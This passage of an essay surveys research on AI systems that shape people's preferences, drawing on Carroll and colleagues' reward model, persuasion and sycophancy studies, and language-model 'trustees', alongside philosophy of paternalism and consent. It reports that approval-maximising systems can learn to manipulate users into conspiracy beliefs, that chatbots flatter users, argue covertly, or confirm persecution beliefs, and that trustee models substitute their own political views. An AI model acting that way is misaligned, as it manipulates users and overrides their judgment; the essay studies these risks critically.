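| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he rates the first step at −100. Training that favours the policy with the higher total rating is enough to produce this result, even if the system has no plan to manipulate him.

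Systems that recommend videos or posts come close to this objective when their designers train them to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects the user's outlook at that moment. The city's system would do the same if it maximised the sum of its yearly approval rates. It could then choose long shifts that residents dislike in the first year, because they would come to love the long weekends and approve for many years afterwards.

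Carroll and colleagues argue that the totals mean something only if we can compare and add scores that Bob gives at different times. Defending the system on the grounds that influenced Bob really is satisfied, and that a total of 800 is better than 100, depends on that assumption. They also consider letting the original Bob protect himself by objecting more strongly over longer horizons. With a horizon of ten steps, he could rate the first step at −1,000 instead of −100. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the escalation would never end.

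That answer puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the sum settles the matter, but it doesn't prove the sum wrong. Another of their examples is more persuasive. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100.

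Diana's example is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people who would protect Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right, no formula that uses only these scores can give the correct answer in both cases. We would have to consider how each change came about and whether the new outlook depends on false beliefs. Colburn, Enoch and Pettigrew ask similar questions about a preference's history when they assess consent.

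### Why initial preferences are no safer

The system could instead score every step by the evaluations the person had at the start:

$$U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

It would then gain nothing by making Bob easier to please. If he starts with his original outlook, it leaves him alone.

But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. At every step, it counts showing him a conspiracy theory as 100 and doing nothing as −100. If Bob recovers his original outlook, he will rate the next conspiracy theory at −100, but the system will still count it as 100 and show it to him, and he will become a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences every year might not help, because an influenced Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

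In the city, lock-in would be worst for people whose preferences had already adapted to deprivation. If residents of a poor district said in the first year that they had no use for evening buses, a system that kept following those answers would have no reason to provide any. It would even have a reason to discourage residents from wanting them.

Serving people's initial preferences can also lead them into lives they hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant that scores everything by this ambition persuades him to become one. He finds that he dislikes the life and rates every step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him to write.

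### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Several of them refer to "inaction", which means a policy of never intervening.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system can gain by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
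| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | It can lock in old preferences or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave their development as it would be under inaction | It rules out good influence as well as bad, and may allow little except inaction |
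| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, with no regard for later ones | Some harmful influence pays immediately, and the system can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that state, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | One dissenting evaluation can rule out everything except inaction |

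The last objective, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes only if every evaluation the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is again the expected total score by evaluation $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other scores higher by one evaluation without scoring lower by another. This allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome or at least not mind. In Bob's case, his original outlook rules out ever showing him conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes.

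Real-time and final reward turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Initial, natural-shifts and myopic reward leave him alone if he starts with his original outlook, but they push Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect both men but leave Diana on the couch. Privileged reward can get all three cases right if the designers choose a different standard for each, but then they have already decided what counts as good influence.

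Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. These invented examples prove that an objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in a real city, and eight failures don't show that every possible objective must fail. The comparison between Bob and Diana applies more broadly, to any formula based only on the scores, but it depends on the judgment that the two deserve different treatment.

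Designers can also change how far ahead the system plans. Compared with doing nothing, influencing Bob lowers the score by 110 points at the first step and raises it by 90 at each later step, so it increases the total only if the system counts at least two later steps. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a class of simple cases in which the influence is permanent, that a system maximising real-time reward will influence a person if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average score after the influence would be higher than the best average available without it.

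A shorter horizon would prevent that, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Misleading headlines attract clicks today and make readers lose trust later, so a recommender that ignores later effects is rewarded for promoting them. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. If the city set its system to optimize only for the next survey, the system would have less incentive to cultivate a taste for long weekends over five years, but more incentive to hand out cash the week before the survey.

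### Limiting influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model but object that its most cautious objective, ParetoUD, would often recommend doing nothing, a weakness Carroll and colleagues had acknowledged. Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They also want to separate layers of preference that the earlier model combines, from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's identity to abstract values.

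Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while keeping its influence within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set the person's layers of preference against one another, for example by encouraging her to earn money for her family through hours that keep her away from them.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back with the preferences she has at the end, she should have few regrets about what happened.
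- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect her preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For bounded influence, they measure the distance at each time $t$ between her expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline policy $\pi_0$:

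$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

This distance must never exceed a maximum $\delta_{\max}$, and its sum over time must not exceed a budget $B$.

Bob's case illustrates why several limits are needed. If reflective endorsement were the only limit, the system could make him a conspiracy theorist, because he would be glad of it afterwards. Requiring epistemic integrity as well would prevent this, since his new preferences would depend on false beliefs.

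A taste for long weekends is harder to catch. It need not involve a false belief, it may fit well with residents' other goals, and they may endorse it at the end. That leaves bounded influence as the main safeguard, but it depends on the size of the budget, which Kanwal and Tran don't set. They also leave open how to measure distance between preferences and which baseline to use, choices they say involve value judgments. If the city applied their formula to the average resident, it could miss a rule that pushed half the population one way and half the other.

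Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention suits preventing manipulation but not cases where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A limit on changing preferences that protected residents from a new taste for long weekends would also slow efforts to help a hungry widow expect more for herself. Their framework usefully makes such choices explicit, but somebody still has to judge which changes are improvements.

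### How far AI systems move people's views

Whether these incentives matter in practice depends partly on how easily AI systems can change what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

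| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

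The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A new opinion after one of these conversations may therefore be better or worse informed than the old one, and an opinion survey would not show which.

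When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had agreed to discuss a political question for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

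The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, which probably explains much of the difference. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

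Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that impressive results in studies have not led to persuasion on the same scale in the real world. The covert effect couldn't explain a rise in approval from 55% to 80%, but a one-point shift could decide a referendum on the charter if residents were almost evenly split.

Telling people a chatbot's aim appears to make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy proposals, in which some participants first saw a card stating the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every proposal, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simple label had little effect. If the city's system sent residents messages about fares, this result would be a reason to show them the system's objective as well.

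### Do people prefer answers that flatter them?

A system that can change people's opinions and is trained on their approval will learn to change them only if doing so earns more approval than serving people well. Researchers have looked for something similar in chatbots, which developers often train on users' ratings. They use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the facts don't justify it.

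In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers. They also had more trust in the sycophantic AI's competence and morality. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a comparison between an ordinary AI system and a version designed to be objective. The objective version had lower average scores for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

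The ordinary system in that comparison was already fairly sycophantic, and two versions designed to flatter people, one mildly and one strongly, did not score higher than it on average for satisfaction or trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated neutral or affirming answers above critical ones, but their ratings fell when the answers became openly sycophantic. The fall seemed smaller in some conflicts about personal relationships. A system that maximises ratings would therefore probably learn to be agreeable without flattering people so much that they notice.

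In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for exchanges that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values. In some, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

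Severe examples were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting a user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average.

These ratings came from users who chose to leave feedback, and a risk of harm may not lead to actual harm. Sharma and colleagues also point out that people may want to defer to a chatbot. Still, they found that some users regretted sending messages the chatbot had written and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had come to believe false claims and acted on them expressed no regret and, like Bob, seemed content with beliefs the system had encouraged.

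An AI system can also get high ratings while harming something its users don't rate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that interaction with other people suffers over time. A chatbot trained only on ratings of its own answers would have no information about that harm. Similarly, a yearly question about fares and shifts could miss how longer shifts affect friendships.

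### From conversations to a whole city

Together, these studies suggest that AI systems can change what people say they want, and that people sometimes approve more of answers that serve them less well. That makes the incentive in Carroll and colleagues' model plausible. But none of the studies trained an AI system to maximise a whole society's approval of its rules and then examined what it learned to do.

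Such a system may have less influence than a chatbot. A chatbot can agree with each user separately, but a city has one evening fare, and lowering it may mean smaller payments to households. Residents also have direct experience of waiting for buses and running out of money, which an argument can't easily change. And they can discuss the system with neighbours who disagree with it.

There is also reason to expect a larger effect in the city. The covert chatbot could influence people only when they mentioned a policy, but nobody in the city can avoid the fares and shift rules. The system can also change preferences without persuading anyone. Laurin's studies of new bans and the Stockholm surveys suggest that people come to favour some policies once they are in force. Velez and colleagues tested an argument inside a chatbot, so we can infer little from their small effect about living under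 a rule for years.

The city could survey residents on random dates that the system doesn't know in advance, so that it can't time its messages to a survey. If persuasion fades as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, messages sent just before a survey could raise approval much more than they changed residents' lasting views.

Lasting changes are harder to detect. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how people's evaluations would have developed if the system had not acted, and the city can't observe that alternative once the system governs everyone. It could delay each major change in some randomly chosen districts and compare what residents want there with what residents want elsewhere. The comparison would be imperfect because people talk to friends in other districts, but it could still show that a new shift rule had given residents a taste for long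 weekends. The city would then have to decide whether it had done to them what the chatbot did to Bob or what the trainer did for Diana.

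## Overriding what people say for their own good

Suppose the city concludes that its shift rules did to residents what the chatbot did to Bob. Residents have come to love their long weekends and say they want to keep them, but the twelve-hour shifts that allow this are damaging their health. The council could order the system to cap shifts at nine hours regardless of the survey results. Even excellent evidence that residents' preferences are a poor guide to their welfare wouldn't by itself entitle the council to overrule them.

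### When a rule is paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests three conditions. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person by doing something, or by failing to do it, if they

- interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy,
- do so without that person's consent, and
- do so only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

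Acting without consent is broader than acting against someone's wishes. If the system hid overtime offers from a nurse to protect her health, she would have neither agreed nor refused, because she wouldn't know it was hiding them. Most laws have several purposes, and Dworkin himself wonders whether "only" makes the condition on motive too strict.

He also distinguishes several kinds of paternalism, which the proposed cap can illustrate:

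| Kind | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Correcting the means a person chooses to her own ends | Capping the shifts of a nurse who puts her health first but underestimates what long shifts do to it |
| Strong | Overriding ends that seem mistaken or irrational | Capping the shifts of a nurse who knows the risk and cares more about long weekends |
| Pure | Restricting only the people it protects | Forbidding workers to accept long shifts |
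| Impure | Restricting other people as well | Fining employers who offer long shifts |
| Moral | Protecting a person's character | Capping shifts because long weekends make people idle |

The council can most easily make its case about the nurse who puts her health first, because it can appeal to her own goals. But the council can't tell from a yes in the yearly survey which nurse gave it.

### Mill's objection and Feinberg's check

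In *On Liberty*, Mill holds that society may use power over an adult against her will only to prevent harm to others. Her own good, he writes, "is not a sufficient warrant". In one paper, Dworkin finds two arguments behind this principle, one about consequences and one about the value of free choice.

Mill's argument from consequences is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than officials do, so interference usually does more harm than good. Dworkin points out that this can establish only a presumption against interference. The council might learn more about twelve-hour shifts from injury records than any nurse could from her own experience. If it could also identify the cases in which interfering helps, Mill's argument would no longer apply to them. But the council could not learn from the records how much a free Friday is worth to a nurse, and her knowledge of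 that is the hardest to replace.

The other argument is that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own. Evidence that she chooses badly doesn't weaken this argument, but Enoch's work on adapted preferences does, since a way of life shaped by injustice may be less her own. Valuing free choice is also compatible with some restrictions. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. The same reasoning might justify the city in banning ten-year contracts that workers can't leave, but it gives much less support to a cap on working hours.

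Mill also allows one kind of interference that looks like an exception. A man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he doesn't speak the language. In Dworkin's version of the example, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the bystander must let him go.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg based what he called soft paternalism on this. When a person isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to give her information or point out faults in her reasoning. If she then makes a voluntary choice, they must respect it. A hard paternalist thinks others may sometimes stop her even when her choice is voluntary.

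Under a soft rule, the system could hold a nurse's twelve-hour contract for a week and send her the injury figures. It could also tell her that people in other towns came to like long weekends only after a rule like this one. Colburn's account of hidden influence suggests this kind of disclosure. If she still wants the contract, she gets it. The delay has to be a real check on what she wants, because reopening the question until she gave up the contract would be overruling her by wearing her down.

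Soft paternalism applies more clearly to ignorance than to adapted preferences. A man about to cross a damaged bridge either knows about the damage or doesn't. But a widow who has always believed that food is for other people may know every relevant fact and reason without any obvious fault. Someone could say that her choice isn't voluntary because deprivation produced it, but if that is enough to make a choice involuntary, a soft paternalist can override nearly everything that a hard paternalist can.

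### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a form of paternalism based on nudges, which steer people towards a choice but leave them free to choose otherwise. For example, an employer can enrol all its staff in a pension plan and let anyone leave who wants to. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some arrangement is inevitable, since even a cafeteria has to put some food first. They hold that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

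Whether a nudge is paternalistic depends on the definition. Dworkin asks why moving fruit to eye level should count as paternalism when giving people information or good arguments does not. The economist Robert Sugden uses a definition under which a government is paternalistic if it intends to correct a person's failure of judgment for her own good, so a nudge can be paternalistic even though it forbids nothing.

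The standard looks like a way to depart from what people choose without substituting anyone else's values. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of it.

On one reading, a person's judgment is whatever she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden says this treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, with settled preferences that policy-makers can recover by removing the errors. He sees no good psychological evidence that such an agent exists. If customers' error-free choices still depended on how a cafeteria displayed its food, the manager could not use those choices to decide where to put the cake.

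Sugden also objects to how Thaler and Sunstein identify errors. They argue that so many Americans are overweight that not all of them can be choosing the best diet for themselves. Sugden replies that they are inferring the error from the result. Someone who has eaten fatty food for years, and believes he eats sensibly, does not think he is making a mistake.

On the other reading, people do acknowledge the mistake. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews before dinner, and his guests thanked him because they had been eating them while wishing they would stop. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted the nudge but doubts that such cases are common. He imagines asking Jane, who is seriously overweight, why she picks cake over fruit. She might admit that she can't resist it, or she might say that she doesn't want to live to a great age, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that experts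 keep changing their advice. Only the first answer concedes that she is acting against her own judgment.

### Sunstein's reply and Sugden's answer

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that he and Thaler openly embrace paternalism, and that the standard exists to constrain it. A satellite navigation device can find the way better than the driver can, but the driver picks the destination. He thinks most nudges similarly help people reach ends they already have. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wants to quit smoking, and gruesome pictures on cigarette packets help him. Both are glad of the nudge and would have welcomed it beforehand.

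Sunstein concedes that other cases are harder. Mary likes whichever health plan is her default, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with broad cover, and has no wish to switch. Thomas, who is seriously ill, has an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it and refuses it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, and he is content either way. For such cases, Sunstein thinks policy-makers have to investigate welfare directly or look at what informed people actively choose. The standard still excludes options that people would dislike afterwards.

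Replying in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) accepts cases like Luke's but denies that Thomas has a settled judgment even after the nudge. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that frames the risks the other way and wish he had refused. Because his judgment depends on the context, his doctor can't use it to decide which context to create. Sugden also thinks that if expertise people choose to use is paternalistic, as the comparison with navigation devices implies, then so are mechanics and chefs, and the word no longer means anything useful.

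Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people acknowledge problems of self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had a self-control issue, though only 15% agreed strongly. Sugden points out that the question covered any issue, large or small, in any part of life, and that it began by saying that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use devices to restrain themselves. He cites a news report that customers of a British betting firm used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. The firm had 2.7 million online customers, so that is about 0.1% of them a week, or at most 6% in a year if nobody used it twice. This is weak evidence too, since people can know that they lack self-control and still not use the button.

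Sugden's argument about Mary and Thomas is stronger than Sunstein's, and Sunstein largely concedes this by turning to welfare. Some defenders of nudges share the doubts of *Nudge*'s critics that there are hidden preferences to recover. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice, but defends nudges using a different standard for judging when people choose badly.

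Mary's case matters most for a system that maximises approval. Suppose the system can make household payments weekly or monthly by default. Residents on weekly payments like the steady income, those on monthly payments like having a large sum at once, and hardly anyone switches. If approval is 80% under either default, the system can use residents' judgment to rule out a third scheme that everyone would hate, but not to choose between these two.

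### When the intervention changes the judge

Some interventions change people's values so deeply that their judgment of the change depends on when they are asked. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard in their title gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, which change a person's life and values. People might be happy with whichever option they chose. Paul and Sunstein think direct measures of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives are comparable.

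In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) develops the problem with two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew uses numbers to represent how much each person values being a parent and being child-free at a given time. Anyone who stays child-free keeps their original values.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
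| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the government nudges the happy parent into adopting. He is delighted afterwards, but only because the nudge changed his values, and he didn't want this life beforehand. Requiring people to prefer the outcome both before and after would block this nudge, since he at first preferred the child-free life. But it would allow nudging the unhappy parent, who prefers parenthood at both times and ends up with a life he values at 12 instead of 120.

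Pettigrew's solution is to let the person deciding speak for all his selves, past, present and future, and to weight their values. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, the unhappy parent's value for adopting is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 = 99$$

This is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails, as Pettigrew thinks it should. For the happy parent, the same weights give

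$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 128 = 38$$

This is more than 12, so the repaired test permits the nudge that made the original test look too permissive. With these numbers, it permits the nudge whenever the future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight.

That should worry anyone who wants to apply the test to a powerful system, because the test lets very strong approval later outweigh an objection now, as did the objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew allows people to ignore future selves whose values they find morally abhorrent, but that exception would rarely cover a taste for long weekends, which few people find abhorrent.

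A further difficulty is that many people have never set the weights. Pettigrew considers a nudge to raise someone's pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. Whether the nudge serves her ends depends on how much she cares about her retired self, and on whether caring very little is a mistake or simply her preference. Economists and philosophers disagree on the second question, so anyone who applies the test has to take a side.

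The council's cap has the same problem. Residents who love long weekends oppose it now and may well favour it after a year of shorter shifts. Asking them afterwards would justify the cap, but the same test would also have justified the rule that produced the long weekends.

### Language models as delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a related dispute about whether elected representatives should be delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or trustees, who vote for what they judge best. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that a representative who follows their opinion over his own judgment betrays them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in each role.

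OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented American voters with varied backgrounds. GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on proposals on these voters' behalf. Some proposals covered five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Others covered contested subjects, such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. Each proposal also had a version reworded so that a yes vote meant the opposite.

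As a delegate, the model predicted how the person in the biography would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off that person would be after a yes and after a no. In one version it gave each outcome a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores like this:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the score for period $t$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the future counts. Suppose a cap on shifts costs a worker income now but protects her health later. A yes to the cap scores 30 in the first period and 60 in each of the other five, while a no scores 50 in all six. If all periods count equally ($\alpha = 1$), yes has the higher total, 330 to 300. If each period counts a fifth as much as the one before ($\alpha = 0.2$), no has the higher total, about 62 to 45. Another version weighed one short-term score against one long-term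 score.

The researchers also asked each model for its own view, without any biography. On contested proposals, trustees that emphasised the long term agreed with that default view more often than delegates did:

| Model | Delegate's agreement with the model's own view | Long-term trustee's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
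| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

For example, delegates cast 59% of votes for more immigration on average, and trustees cast 92%. The models' views leaned liberal, so conservatives lost the most. For Republican profiles, agreement with the model on contested proposals rose from 19% to 62%, but for Democratic profiles it fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement also rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

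Trustees generally moved closer to the experts on subjects where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for low-income ones. Only GPT-4o mini moved away from the experts on average, mainly because its answers on modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

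Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between respecting people's views and making well-informed decisions. But every model's default view already matched the experts' view on all five subjects. The trustees may therefore have drifted towards the model's default view on every subject, and that view happened to be right on the subjects where the researchers could check. To separate good judgment from drift, researchers would need questions on which a model's default view is wrong and its reasoning about a person's interests could correct it.

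The voters were also invented, so nobody could confirm that delegates voted as real people would or that trustees served anyone's interests. Asking how a policy affects a voter can also overlook her reasons for voting. A Republican who opposes universal healthcare may think it wrong in principle, even if she would gain from it. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment illustrates a serious problem for the council. If it told its system to serve residents' long-term interests, the system's political views might replace the residents' own on the questions where they disagree, and the votes alone would not reveal this.

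### Do people want to be overruled?

Many people say they approve of government steering. In *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017) asked about 1,000 people in each of eight countries whether they approved of 15 policies, including calorie labels, healthy food in prominent places and green electricity by default. They found strong majority support in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, with extremely high approval in China and South Korea. Approval was markedly lower in Japan. *Trusting nudges*, a later survey of Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States, found strong majorities for all 15 policies.

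Public support for nudges depends on the policy. According to The Marketing Society's *Go on, nudge me*, 80% of Americans approved of automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans and 74% of graphic warnings on cigarette packets, but 73% disapproved of a default that gave $50 of a person's tax return to the Red Cross unless they opted out. *Which nudges get support?* (2025) reports that support is highest for nudges that are transparent and make people think.

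The Loop's *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves* describes a study in which Americans preferred taxes and bans to nudges for improving diets and reducing smoking. A preference for freedom therefore doesn't explain all of the support for gentle measures.

These surveys are better evidence of what governments could do without much public opposition than of what individuals want for themselves. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber recorded whether people approved, but not how strongly. *Trusting nudges* found that approval is correlated with trust in public institutions, so approval may reflect confidence in the government more than a wish for its help. Sugden adds that people may approve of a nudge because they think it is good for others, and accept it for themselves as a minor inconvenience. He notes that studies conflict on whether support changes when the question is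 about "you" instead of "people". Sunstein himself accepts in *Do People Like Nudges?* (2016) that evidence about people's views cannot resolve the ethical questions.

A person can still sincerely want a rule that binds her. Suppose 70% of residents vote for the nine-hour cap because they know they would otherwise keep accepting long weekends. For these voters, the cap works like the gambler's panic button. They have consented to it, so it isn't paternalistic towards them under Dworkin's conditions, even on a Friday when they would rather be at home.

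Ivo voted against the cap. He has read the injury figures and still wants his long weekends. The cap interferes with his choices without his consent, and if the majority included him to protect his health, it is paternalistic towards him no matter how many of his neighbours want it for themselves. Dworkin distinguishes between good done to people with their consent and good thrust upon them, and the cap does the first for those neighbours and the second to Ivo.

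The majority might have another reason to apply the cap to Ivo. If employers promote people who accept twelve-hour shifts, his willingness puts pressure on everyone else to accept them too, as with the workers who accept Saturday shifts because their colleagues do. A cap that protects other workers from that pressure isn't paternalistic towards Ivo, although the majority still has to justify restricting him to protect others.

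The city could test how much this reason matters by offering a voluntary cap first. Any resident could tell the system not to assign her shifts of more than nine hours, and would have to give a month's notice to lift the limit. If the people who sign up keep their promotions and get the rest they wanted, extending the cap to Ivo would protect only him.

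## What people would accept, or come to accept

Ivo voted against the nine-hour cap, so the council can't say he consented to it. It might say instead that he would consent if he thought clearly about his health, or that in a year he will be glad of the cap. Both claims rely on consent that Ivo hasn't given. An AI system that could forecast people's answers would make such claims easier to support, and the council might then be tempted not to ask him at all.

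### A contract nobody signed

The political philosopher John Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles of justice without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. He argued that they would choose equal liberty for everyone and allow only inequalities that benefit the worst-off. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1973) writes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and asks why this one should matter to people who never agreed to it.

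When people sign a contract, their signature is a reason to hold them to it, even if signing was a mistake. If they only would have signed, then only the reasons they would have had for signing can justify the terms. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is worth far more. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday doesn't make it fair for a court to force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The city would make the same mistake if it charged residents a fare they now oppose and justified it by saying they would have accepted it in the first year.

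Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent can matter when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion at that moment, he loses nothing when the doctor gives it without consulting him.

### The patient who can't answer

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, uses the unconscious patient to work out when hypothetical consent matters. He first has to answer an argument that it never does any work:

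1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because she wants to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.

So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to go on living, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing.

Enoch accepts everything except the last step, that the patient's consent adds nothing. She might want to live because she loves her family, fears death, or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, because if any of these reasons would be enough, what matters is that she would consent.

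This reply works less well for the claim that Ivo would accept the cap if he were rational. To say what a rational person would accept, the council has to judge which reasons are good. It could defend the cap with those reasons directly, and mentioning Ivo's hypothetical consent would not strengthen them.

Enoch then compares three unconscious patients who need blood:

| Patient | Would the patient consent if conscious? | Enoch's view of a transfusion |
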